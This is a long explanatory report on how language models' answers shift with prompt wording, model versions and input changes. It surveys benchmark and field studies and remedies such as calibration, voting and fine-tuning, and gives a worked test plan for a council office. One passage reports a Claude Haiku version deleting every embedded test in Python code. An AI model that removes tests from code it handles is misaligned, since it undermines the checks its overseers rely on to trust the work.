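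To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it gave misleading information through a lack of reasonable care, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

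The ruling doesn't establish why the chatbot gave a wrong answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model, and the case shouldn't be cited as an example of distribution shift or prompt sensitivity. Business Law Today also notes that the ruling isn't a court decision. Still, the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on the technology. By the same logic, a council whose model gives out an old deadline could hardly excuse itself by pointing to the training data.

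The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets duties in advance. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout their lifetime. The article sets no numerical thresholds and has no specific requirement for answers that change with the wording of a prompt. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers suppliers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based.

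These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates back, partly because the technical standards were late:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
| --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Products already under EU safety law, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
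| Systems in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities and in use before that date | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A British council is outside the EU, but an Irish one would have to work out whether its tool is high-risk. A tool that only sorts letters probably isn't, while one that decides who gets a benefit probably is. A system launched in 2026 is likely to need a new model well before 2030. If replacing a retired model counts as a significant change in design under the rule about existing systems, the office could have to meet the duties years earlier than it expects.

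## What has been measured in hospitals, offices and research teams?

The council office example is invented, and most of the tests so far used exam questions or short puzzles. For real occupations, the most common evidence comes from domain benchmarks, which test models on an occupation's subject matter. Simulations are closer to practice because the model does a realistic version of the job. Studies of systems already in use are the closest, but they make it hardest to separate the effect of wording from other causes of failure.

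### Medical questions

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested five models on MedMCQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are general models, while BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT specialise in medicine. Some prompts replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and others rearranged or rephrased the sentences. Alkaeed reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the sentence structure changed.

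In one example, the model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. When the case was reworded with synonyms, the model kept the diagnosis but changed the field names in its JSON reply, so a hospital's software might not have found the answer. When the sentences were rearranged, it diagnosed pulmonary oedema, which is fluid in the lungs and needs different treatment.

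The percentages are weak evidence, though. The paper's main measure is the share of "valid" responses, which isn't necessarily the share of correct ones. Each condition used 100 questions, so a fall of 5 points could come from about five of them. Some of the changes also altered the meaning, as when the synonym program replaced "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". GPT-3.5 is also several generations old.

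A larger benchmark study, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), found that changing vocabulary lowered scores more than changing sentence structure, whereas Alkaeed found the opposite. The study tested 23 models, partly on AMEGA, a medical benchmark that scores adherence to clinical guidelines. The average score fell by 1.25 points when the vocabulary changed and by 0.54 when the sentence structure changed.

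Missing information may matter more than either. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, found that removing details from the text did more harm than other variations. A doctor would also do worse with details missing, so this isn't prompt sensitivity. The earlier experiment on the style of patients' messages is closer to clinical practice than these benchmarks, but it also didn't follow patients whose doctors used a model.

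### An IT support desk

The closest thing to a customer-service benchmark comes from the software company ServiceNow. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) had 11 models summarise support cases and chats, answer questions from documents, and extract details from requests. The cases were based on 420 invented IT problems, such as a proxy that blocks file syncing.

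The researchers changed the spelling, spacing, tone or language, moved sections of the prompt, or asked for output in a format such as JSON instead of free text. They also ran each original prompt twice to see how much the answers varied when the prompt stayed the same.

They report that small changes reduced performance by up to 40 percentage points, but their score doesn't measure performance in the usual sense. A case counts against a model if the two answers differ in meaning and any quality rating changes, whether up or down. If half of the answers differ in meaning and 30% of those also change in quality, the score is

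1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85

A better answer therefore lowers the score just as much as a worse one. Subtracting the score from 100% gives the share of cases where the quality changed:

| Change to the prompt | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.2 | Ministral 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.7% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| Spelling, spacing, tone and similar | 14.5% | 9.3% | 7.5% | 23.9% |
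| Output format | 16.0% | 8.8% | 10.6% | 25.5% |
| Order of sections | 23.7% | 8.8% | 21.1% | 36.7% |
| Whole task in another language | 20.8% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 43.0% |
| Different languages for input and output | 17.9% | 9.4% | 12.3% | 46.6% |

The "up to 40 points" refers to Llama's rise from 7.2% to 46.6%. For GPT-5.2, changing the prompt added only 2 to 4 points to the variation between identical runs. This is a much smaller effect than the averages suggest, and it is consistent with other signs that the best models have become less sensitive to prompt changes.

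A model with a good overall score can still do badly in a particular output format. Ministral came third overall, but its score fell to 58% when the output had to be in YAML. Gemma 3 12B never produced valid XML, another format for structured data. An office whose software needs one of these formats would have to test that format separately.

GPT-4.1 wrote the test cases, judged most of the answers, and was also one of the models tested. Bogavelli and colleagues had language experts check the translated instructions but not the translated cases, so translation errors may account for part of the language effect.

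### Models that grade other models' work

Many organisations now use a model to judge other models' answers, as Bogavelli and colleagues did. If rewording the judge's instructions changes its verdict, a system can appear to improve or get worse when it has not changed.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this with 25 judge models and 880 items that people had already labelled. They gave each judge the same item under two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and ran each wording twice. The cost of rewording is

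(agreement between identical prompts) − (agreement between reworded prompts)

The table shows, in percentage points, the disagreement that remains after subtracting the disagreement between repeats. For yes-or-no verdicts, the expected value of this remainder is the average of (q₁ − q₂)², as in the earlier calculation. The averages exclude results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

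| Judge's task | Average | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 6.2 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Choose the reply that people preferred | 4.5 | Not completed | 1.9 |
| Choose the passage that better answers a question | 3.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Judges from the same company tend to behave alike, so 25 models provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would. After allowing for this, the researchers were confident of a loss above 2 points, their threshold for practical importance, only for coherence and factual correctness.

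Most changes in coherence ratings were of one point. When the researchers grouped the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A company that only wants to know whether a summary is good enough is therefore less affected than one that tracks the exact rating.

How a company runs the judge can matter more than the wording of the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating to 99.8% of summaries when asked twice through a direct connection, but to only 68.4% inside an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty. Agreement between two wordings of the prompt also fell, from 79.2% to 56.0%. The measured effect of rewording, which is the gap between these two kinds of agreement, shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points only because the judge had become so inconsistent with itself.

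The study replaces an earlier version that Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew. In that version, the better candidate always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfectly accurate and stable. The new version fixes this, but no independent person or model has confirmed that the two instructions in each of its 40 pairs mean the same thing. It also includes no OpenAI models.

### Can a model follow instructions written for people?

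Researchers who need to sort thousands of texts usually write a codebook, which explains the categories to human annotators. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, turned three codebooks from experimental economics into prompts. One was for deciding whether a player's message contained a promise, and the other two were for rating how many steps ahead a player was thinking. The benchmark uses real research data, with labels that two human annotators had agreed on.

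The table shows accuracy for the strongest and one of the weakest of the four models:

| Task | Model | One-line instructions | Full codebook | Codebook and examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promises | GPT-5.4 | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | 64.1% | 63.3% | 78.5% |
| Strategy in a voting game | GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | 53.1% | 70.8% | 82.8% |
| Strategy in coordination games | GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% |
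| | Qwen3.5 9B | 38.8% | 64.4% | 68.2% |

Adding information to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 37 points, while changing the layout had little effect. With the full codebook, only one of 12 comparisons between layouts was statistically significant for GPT-5.4, and none was for Qwen. With one-line instructions, three were significant for GPT-5.4 and six for Qwen, but the differences didn't consistently favor one layout. Translating the codebook into another language and back changed accuracy by less than a point when the prompt had no examples. GPT-5.4 did about as well when the codebook still included the payment and software instructions meant for human annotators.

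Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that prompt sensitivity probably results from vague prompts or small models. Their study is good evidence that offices don't need to search for one special prompt layout. It is weaker evidence about individual cases, because they used McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other and so misses changes that cancel out.

The codebooks were also unusually thorough, running to 1,000 to 1,500 words and defining their categories with formal models. A council's one-page guide to its departments is probably closer to the shorter prompts.

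### When changed labels change a conclusion

In research, a few changed labels can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Suppose a researcher compares 500 texts from each of two political parties, and a model labels 150 of one party's and 180 of the other's as "economic". The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the parties didn't differ, is about 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researcher reports a difference. If five of the 180 labels change, the p-value rises to about 0.09 and the result is no longer significant.

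In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used a realistic simulation of research to measure how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

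Their overall risk combines three error rates:

risk = ½ × (false findings + missed findings + reversed findings)

The first rate is a share of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, and the other two are shares of the hypotheses where they did. Halving the sum therefore gives both groups equal weight. For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, the risk was ½ × (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) ≈ 31%. For the smallest models it reached 50%, only slightly below the 53% that random labels would give.

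More accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but didn't remove it. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 96 out of 100 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Results near the 0.05 significance threshold were the most fragile, with the rate of false findings approaching 70%. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since almost any disturbance can push a borderline result across the threshold.

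Someone who wanted to find a significant difference could usually choose a model and prompt that produced one. This was possible for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was actually none, and for 69.7% when only the seven best models were used.

Baumann and colleagues found that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in these errors. But their calculation doesn't test how much wording matters, because it compares prompts with and without examples, and short prompts with detailed ones, but not paraphrases of the same prompt. It also includes labelling accuracy as a separate factor, so it attributes any benefit that a better prompt brings by improving accuracy to accuracy rather than to prompt design. All the factors together explained only 15% of the total variation.

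In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski measured the accuracy of the labels but did not test whether a researcher would draw fewer wrong conclusions from them. The newer models and longer codebooks in the study might well have that effect.

### Simulated hiring and customer service

Very few experiments on hiring or customer service change only the form of an input. The earlier résumé experiment did, because it changed only the order of the two résumés. Studies that change an applicant's name or background can reveal discrimination, but those details carry information about the person, so the studies test something other than wording.

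The closest equivalent in customer service is the experiment that reworded requests to a simulated airline desk. Neither experiment affected real job applications or bookings.

### What teams with working agents report

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that organisations already use, through interviews with 20 teams and 86 survey responses about systems in full use or in a pilot. When asked about their top development priority, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users. Another 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

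Teams deal with unreliability mainly by limiting what an agent can do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, which limits how far errors can build up. Some of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access or had an expert approve each action. At least one kept an old model running alongside a newer one because the upgrade would have broken its workflow.

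The study's best-known figure is that 74% of systems rely on people to check the output, but only 31 respondents answered that question, so 74% is about 23 systems. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test cases with known answers and relied on user feedback, live comparisons of two versions or similar methods.

*AlphaEval* (2026) reports a similar lack of testing in a survey of 27 companies that sell AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that model updates improved their products. Nineteen left testing to developers as a side task, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging whether the system worked.

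Both samples are small, and Pan and colleagues found many of their respondents through conferences and professional networks. They also looked for systems that had reached users, so teams that gave up because their agent was too unreliable are probably missing. The survey ended in October 2025, and teams may trust current models with longer tasks.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence that unreliable answers need not ruin the work comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer.

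The company came close to that goal after ten months. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with experience. Under the strictest comparison, which allowed for changes affecting everyone in a given month, AI users produced about 1.5 times as much as before. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The shares of pull requests that developers later reversed or had to fix stayed about the same.

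Hundreds of people must have phrased their requests in very different ways, and several new models came out during the study. If changes in wording or model had regularly put bad code into the finished product, one would expect more reversals. The study is therefore evidence, from actual work, against the claim that such changes make outputs unreliable.

The share of reversed changes is a limited measure. If it stays the same while output doubles, the number of reversals doubles too. It also counts only the problems that somebody noticed. He and colleagues chose an unusually favourable company, with unlimited access to AI tools, and describe the gains as more of an upper bound than an industry average.

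Reviewers did the extra checking, each handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The flat reversal rate therefore doesn't show that the company could have managed without checks.

Gains were much smaller in the company's older code, and barely visible in its oldest projects. One possible reason is distribution shift, since a company's old private code may look unlike anything in a model's training data. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for COBOL, an old programming language that still runs many important business systems. Most COBOL code is private, so model developers can't train on it. The paper's tests alter COBOL programs without changing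 what the programs do, then check whether a system still translates them properly into Java. But old code is also often tangled and poorly documented, which makes it hard for people to work with too, and He and colleagues didn't separate these causes.

Other evidence on human checking is mixed. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI-written review comments are valid. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured what people did in the public AI projects of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally. For "fleet operators", presumably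 people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI doesn't fully explain why it is low.

### Why code can tolerate bad drafts

Software teams can run a program before they rely on it. Suppose 70% of a model's drafts work, and automatic tests accept all of those but reject 95% of the broken ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the tests would accept 715, of which 15 (about 2%) are broken, and send the other 285 back for another attempt. If the same model got 30% of its decisions on appeals wrong and nobody checked them, all 300 errors in every 1,000 decisions would reach residents.

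Differences between drafts also matter less in programming than in deciding appeals, where two opposite decisions on the same case can't both be right. Two prompts can produce quite different programs that both work, and a draft that fails its tests usually adds only a few minutes of computing.

Most office work has no equivalent of these tests. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose errors become apparent only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Someone checking a benefit decision usually has to look up the rule and work through the case again, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save.

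### Failures without a known cause

Researchers have traced very few failures in working systems to distribution shift or wording. The recurring problems in the interviews by Pan and colleagues were gaps in testing, errors that grew with task complexity, and difficulties with older software and security rules. Wording or a shift in the inputs could have caused some of these problems, but we can't tell from the interviews how often.

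Ordinary records rarely contain enough information to show whether a prompt's wording caused a bad reply. Even the detailed logs that He and colleagues used don't show which model a developer was using. To test the wording, an office would need to run the original prompt and a reworded version several times each on the same model, with the same documents included. It can't do this if the supplier has retired the model by the time a resident complains.

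## What reduces the problem, and what does each remedy cost?

Researchers have tried to make models less sensitive to form by correcting the models' answers, combining several answers, or training the models differently. Most tested their own method on tasks they chose themselves, so the results are hard to compare. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared the main methods using the same test.

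Eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters answered 1,000 examples from each of 52 tasks. The tasks had two to four possible answers and covered subjects such as mathematics, reading comprehension and harassment. The prompts came in ten formats, which differed only in separators, spacing, capitals and numbering. The baseline was few-shot prompting with two solved examples.

| Method | How it works | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Accuracy compared with the baseline |
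| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch calibration | Subtracts the model's average leaning towards each answer | 6 of 8 | Higher for all eight |
| Template ensemble | Averages the probabilities from five formats | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains the model further on labelled examples in many layouts | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

Fine-tuning made the models much more accurate on the tasks, but their results depended on the prompt format about as much as before. The gain in accuracy also came from training on the same 52 tasks. When the models were trained on about 50,000 general examples instead, they scored below the baseline.

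A fourth method, sensitivity-aware decoding, randomly replaces some of the input's tokens and penalizes answers whose probability varies a lot as a result. It needs several model calls per question and ranked last for answer quality.

The way a program obtains the answer also affects how much results vary with the prompt's format. When Gemma 2 9B wrote its answer out, the standard deviation across formats was 16 points. When the researchers picked the option with the highest probability, it was 1.5 points. Scoring by probability isn't reliable on every test, though, because Hua and colleagues found the same model very unstable on science questions when they used that method.

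### Batch calibration

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, start from the same idea as contextual calibration, but measure the model's bias with a batch of real inputs instead of an empty one such as "N/A". In the version that Seleznyov and colleagues used, each label for an input x gets the score

score = log P(label | x) − (1/M) × Σ log P(label | xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the M inputs in the batch. The label with the highest score becomes the answer.

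Suppose the office's prompt makes the model lean towards "Waste", and the only alternative is "Tax":

| Letter | Right answer | Probability of "Waste" | Answer before | Score for "Waste" | Score for "Tax" | Answer after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Waste | 90% | Waste | 0.19 | −0.79 | Waste |
| 2 | Waste | 80% | Waste | 0.08 | −0.10 | Waste |
| 3 | Tax | 70% | Waste | −0.06 | 0.30 | Tax |
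| 4 | Tax | 60% | Waste | −0.21 | 0.59 | Tax |

The average log probability is −0.30 for "Waste" and −1.51 for "Tax". Subtracting these averages is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "Waste" from 50% to 77%, which makes all four answers right.

Zhou and colleagues tested batch calibration on 13 language tasks with Google's PaLM 2. Average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for a small version of the model and from 75.2% to 81.1% for a large one. Contextual calibration lowered the small version's average to 62.4%, partly because it fails on tasks that compare two texts, where using "N/A" for both makes them match and so isn't a neutral input. Batch calibration needs no extra model calls and worked well with only about ten unlabelled inputs.

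The correction's weakness is that it pushes the answers towards an even split. Suppose nine of ten letters are about waste and one is about tax, and the model sorts them all correctly. It gives "Waste" a probability of 90% for five of the waste letters, 70% for the other four, and 10% for the tax letter. The correction again moves the cut-off to about 77%, so the four letters at 70% go to the tax department and accuracy falls from 100% to 60%.

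Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by removing examples until 90% of those left in each task had the same answer. This is label shift, though they call it covariate shift. On the original tasks, batch calibration ranked better than plain few-shot prompting, averaging 2.6 against 2.9 among five methods (lower is better). On the uneven tasks it ranked worse, at 3.2 against 2.7. Batch calibration in its basic form is therefore a poor choice for an office whose mix of letters changes every month.

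Zhou and colleagues also describe a version whose strength users can adjust with labelled examples. It added one point of accuracy on average. It could in principle weaken the correction when the labels are uneven, but they didn't test it on data where one label had a 90% majority. Like contextual calibration, both versions need the model's probabilities.

### Averaging and voting

Another approach is to put each letter through several templates and average the resulting probabilities, as Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) proposed in *Mind Your Format*. With five templates, Llama 2 70B's accuracy on film reviews rose from 83% to 95%, and the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five templates. The office has to call the model once per template for every letter, for as long as it uses the system.

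Choosing one good template would take fewer resources, but the choice rarely carries over to another model. On each dataset, Voronov and colleagues compared pairs of models by their ten best templates out of 30. Only a few pairs shared as many as seven, while two random sets of ten would share three or four.

A single bad template can change the answer when probabilities are averaged. Suppose four templates give "Waste" a probability of 55% and the fifth, a bad one, gives it 5%. The average is (4 × 55% + 5%) / 5 = 45%, so the answer becomes "Tax". In a majority vote, "Waste" wins four to one, however low its probability under the fifth template. Seleznyov and colleagues found that a single poor format sometimes made their ensembles perform worse.

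However, voting ignores how much probability each template gives its answer. If there are two possible answers, and three templates give the right one 45% while two give it 95%, averaging the probabilities picks the right answer but voting doesn't. Voronov and colleagues also found that voting did poorly on tasks with many possible answers, which matters to an office that has to choose among 30 departments.

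Voting needs only the text of the answers, so Seleznyov and colleagues could try it on two large models from 2025, using ten of the tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean spread | Accuracy with voting | Mean spread with voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points | 62.5% | 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points | 74.2% | 2.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points | | |
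| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points | | |

The large models were far steadier than the small ones, although their spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting cut the spread by about two fifths but left accuracy almost unchanged. Newer models have replaced these models, so the figures are more useful for judging voting than for judging current models. They also don't include the number of answers that flipped.

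### Why voting steadies answers without correcting many

Taking a majority vote over three calls raises accuracy on letters the model usually gets right and lowers it on letters the model usually gets wrong. If each call is independently right with probability q, the majority is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). Accuracy therefore rises from 80% to 90% on a letter with q = 80%, but falls from 30% to 22% on one with q = 30%.

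In practice these effects often nearly cancel. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that making three identical calls instead of one changed accuracy on legal documents by between −0.40 and +0.41 points and tripled the cost. Using different set-ups for the three calls raised accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points on the same 30 items, but lowered it by about a point for one model on 93 others. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), voting over ten phrasings raised agreement to 0.95 on a question-sorting task, but the paper warns that greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

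Combining different models doesn't guarantee a gain either. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among twelve models got 88.0% of medical questions right, while the best single model got 88.3%.

Using different prompts can help when each looks for something different. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that twelve prompts examining different aspects of a proof did better at checking it than the best prompt repeated twelve times. The twelve prompts were not rewordings of one request.

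An office can find out with a small test whether voting is worth trying. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives limits on how much voting can improve accuracy, based on the model's current accuracy and how closely its repeated calls agree. If two calls are nearly always right or wrong together, more calls can't improve accuracy much.

### Training on many phrasings

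Training costs more upfront but doesn't raise the price of each call. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets with new kinds of task. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how much each answer's wording overlapped with the correct answer.

Training on several phrasings of each task generally beat training on one. The smallest Llama model's score with the worst phrasing rose from 0.210 to 0.363. But the gap between scores with the best and worst phrasings was still as large as 40% to 57% of the models' performance.

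Two other methods reward consistency directly. One penalises differences between the probabilities a model gives under two phrasings. The other brings the hidden states of equivalent prompts closer together and pushes those of different prompts apart. In tests, both had the intended effect during training, but the improvement mostly disappeared on new tasks, and mixing phrasings usually worked as well or better.

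In his Potsdam thesis, Sadrieh trained two small models to separate hidden states by meaning at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The states did separate, but answers to individual questions varied as much as before or slightly more, and one model's score fell by 4.4 points. This is evidence that bringing the hidden states of equivalent prompts closer together is not enough to stop answers from changing with the prompt's form.

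### When phrasings pull a model in different directions

The thesis also compares the small changes that different phrasings of an example make to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in a single training step. For 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions. Averaging the changes, as ordinary training does, reduced their size by about a fifth.

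If five phrasings pushed each parameter up or down at random, 94% of the parameters would have a conflict. The actual figure was 57%, so the phrasings agreed much more than chance would predict. Their overall directions were also fairly similar.

Sadrieh's merging method, Prompt-TIES, works in three steps:

1. For each phrasing, set the smallest 20% of the changes to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining changes to see whether the total is positive or negative.
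3. Average only the changes that have the same sign as the total.

If three phrasings would change a parameter by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.6, ordinary averaging gives +0.07. The total is positive, so Prompt-TIES averages only the two positive changes and gives +0.4.

Prompt-TIES and a variant that drops changes at random roughly halved the variance of each example's score across phrasings in two small models, with little loss of accuracy overall. Sadrieh trained all the parameters of those models. For the two 8-billion-parameter models he used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters, and the advantage disappeared. The methods also need more memory, because they store a separate set of changes for each phrasing.

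More consistent answers can still be wrong. Sadrieh checked six examples by hand. In four of them, Prompt-TIES made the model give the same answer under every phrasing, but in one of those four, that answer was wrong.

### Training a model on its own majority answer

All of these training methods need correct answers to learn from. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) use the model's own majority answer instead. They put each question to the model in 4 to 15 phrasings. If more than half produce the same answer, they train the model to give that answer under all of them, and to bring its less confident predictions closer to its more confident ones. They skip questions with no majority.

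On 11 datasets, the chance that Qwen2.5 3B gave the same answer to two phrasings of a prompt rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, and its average F1 score rose from 47.5 to 56.5. Training on the majority answer alone produced almost the same gain in agreement, so the second part of the method added little to it.

The majority answer may be wrong. On a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the model became more consistent (agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0%) but slightly worse (F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0). Hejabi and colleagues tested only two models, both with 3 billion parameters, and only on tasks with fixed answers.

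No study cited here shows how well any of these training methods works on a frontier model. Customers usually can't try the methods on one themselves, because suppliers that offer fine-tuning give them little control over how the training is done.

### What a buyer can do without the model's weights

Writing fuller instructions is the easiest remedy to try first. It helped in Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments and, for most kinds of task, in those by Xie and colleagues. Where a supplier offers a structured output mode, using it can guarantee valid JSON, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). That would prevent missing brackets, but the model could still enter the wrong department in the department field.

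**Testing several phrasings on real inputs** is supported by strong evidence, because the best template differs between models and testing only one can miss both a bad worst case and many flips. The office should therefore report the average accuracy, the accuracy of the worst phrasing and the flip rate. Nobody seems to have run a trial of whether offices that report all three then make fewer errors.

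**Keeping the same model version** avoids errors that upgrades introduce. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 3 kept all of the small tests embedded in Python code, Haiku 3.5 deleted every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer models got some cases wrong that their predecessors had got right with the same prompt. But where the new version was a real improvement, going back to the old one could break far more cases than upgrading had.

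Staying on one model version works only until the supplier retires it, usually within 12 to 18 months according to *AI Assurance* (2026), and the model's knowledge becomes more outdated in the meantime. The model's behavior may also change under the same version name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one check the next. The paper suggests that the supplier may have silently changed the model, but ordinary randomness could also explain a single case.

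**Tests can be rerun at every change.** *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running it whenever the model, the prompt or the main documents change. This advice isn't backed by a trial, but *Prompt Migration* (2025) gives an example of such tests catching problems. A company's search product passed all its tests on an older GPT-4. With the same prompts, it passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5.

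The office could **monitor its inputs** by counting letters by department, length and channel, and listing words that didn't appear in last year's letters. This advice, too, hasn't been tested in a trial. A change in the counts doesn't prove that errors have risen, and the counts leave out anything the office doesn't record, so a clerk should also check a random sample. In a sample of 100 letters, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would raise the expected number of errors from 10 to 20, which is usually enough to notice.

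**Sending disagreements to a person** has some of the best direct evidence. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), voting over three runs raised agents' accuracy by at most 2 points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy on the accepted questions by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models. But the agents then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions, so a person would have to handle the rest. *EviSearch* (2026) uses the same idea to extract data from clinical trials. Two agents read each paper differently, and a reviewer checks the values they disagree on.

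The workload could be much lower for a simple sorting task. Suppose two phrasings each sort 90% of the office's 10,000 monthly letters correctly, and on 8% of letters only one of them is right. If a clerk reads those 800 letters and sorts them all correctly, the errors fall from 1,000 to 600. Both phrasings sort the remaining 600 incorrectly, so the clerk won't see those letters unless the phrasings chose different wrong departments.

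### A test plan for the letter-sorting office

The office could test its system as follows:

1. Draw 200 letters at random from the past month, including those that came on paper. A clerk records the right department for each before seeing any of the model's answers.
2. Write five phrasings of the prompt, for example with a numbered list, a different order of departments or a reworded instruction. A second clerk checks that they all mean the same.
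3. Run every letter twice under each phrasing, with the model version and settings the office will actually use. That makes 200 × 5 × 2 = 2,000 calls.

The calls should be cheap. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* puts the cost of three runs of a multi-step question at 3 to 15 cents, so 2,000 runs would cost $20 to $100 at that rate. The clerk's time probably costs more, because labelling the letters takes nearly seven hours at two minutes each.

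Suppose the results are:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | 90% |
| Accuracy of the worst phrasing | 88% |
| One right and one wrong answer, same phrasing | 3% |
| One right and one wrong answer, different phrasings | 8% |

Two runs of the same prompt disagree on 3% of letters, so the change in wording adds about 5 percentage points to reach the 8% disagreement. The margin of error on the 8% is at most about 3 points.

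Average accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, barely smaller than with one call per letter, because the 2,000 calls cover only 200 different letters. With flip rates like these, five equally good phrasings would differ by about 3 points from best to worst through chance alone, so the worst phrasing's 88% is no reason to reject that phrasing.

The plan would reveal a phrasing that fails badly, a large share of unstable letters, or replies that the office's software can't read. It would probably miss a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% after an upgrade. If the office compares one run of each version and 10% of letters change between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. Averaging all ten calls per letter would reduce that error somewhat.

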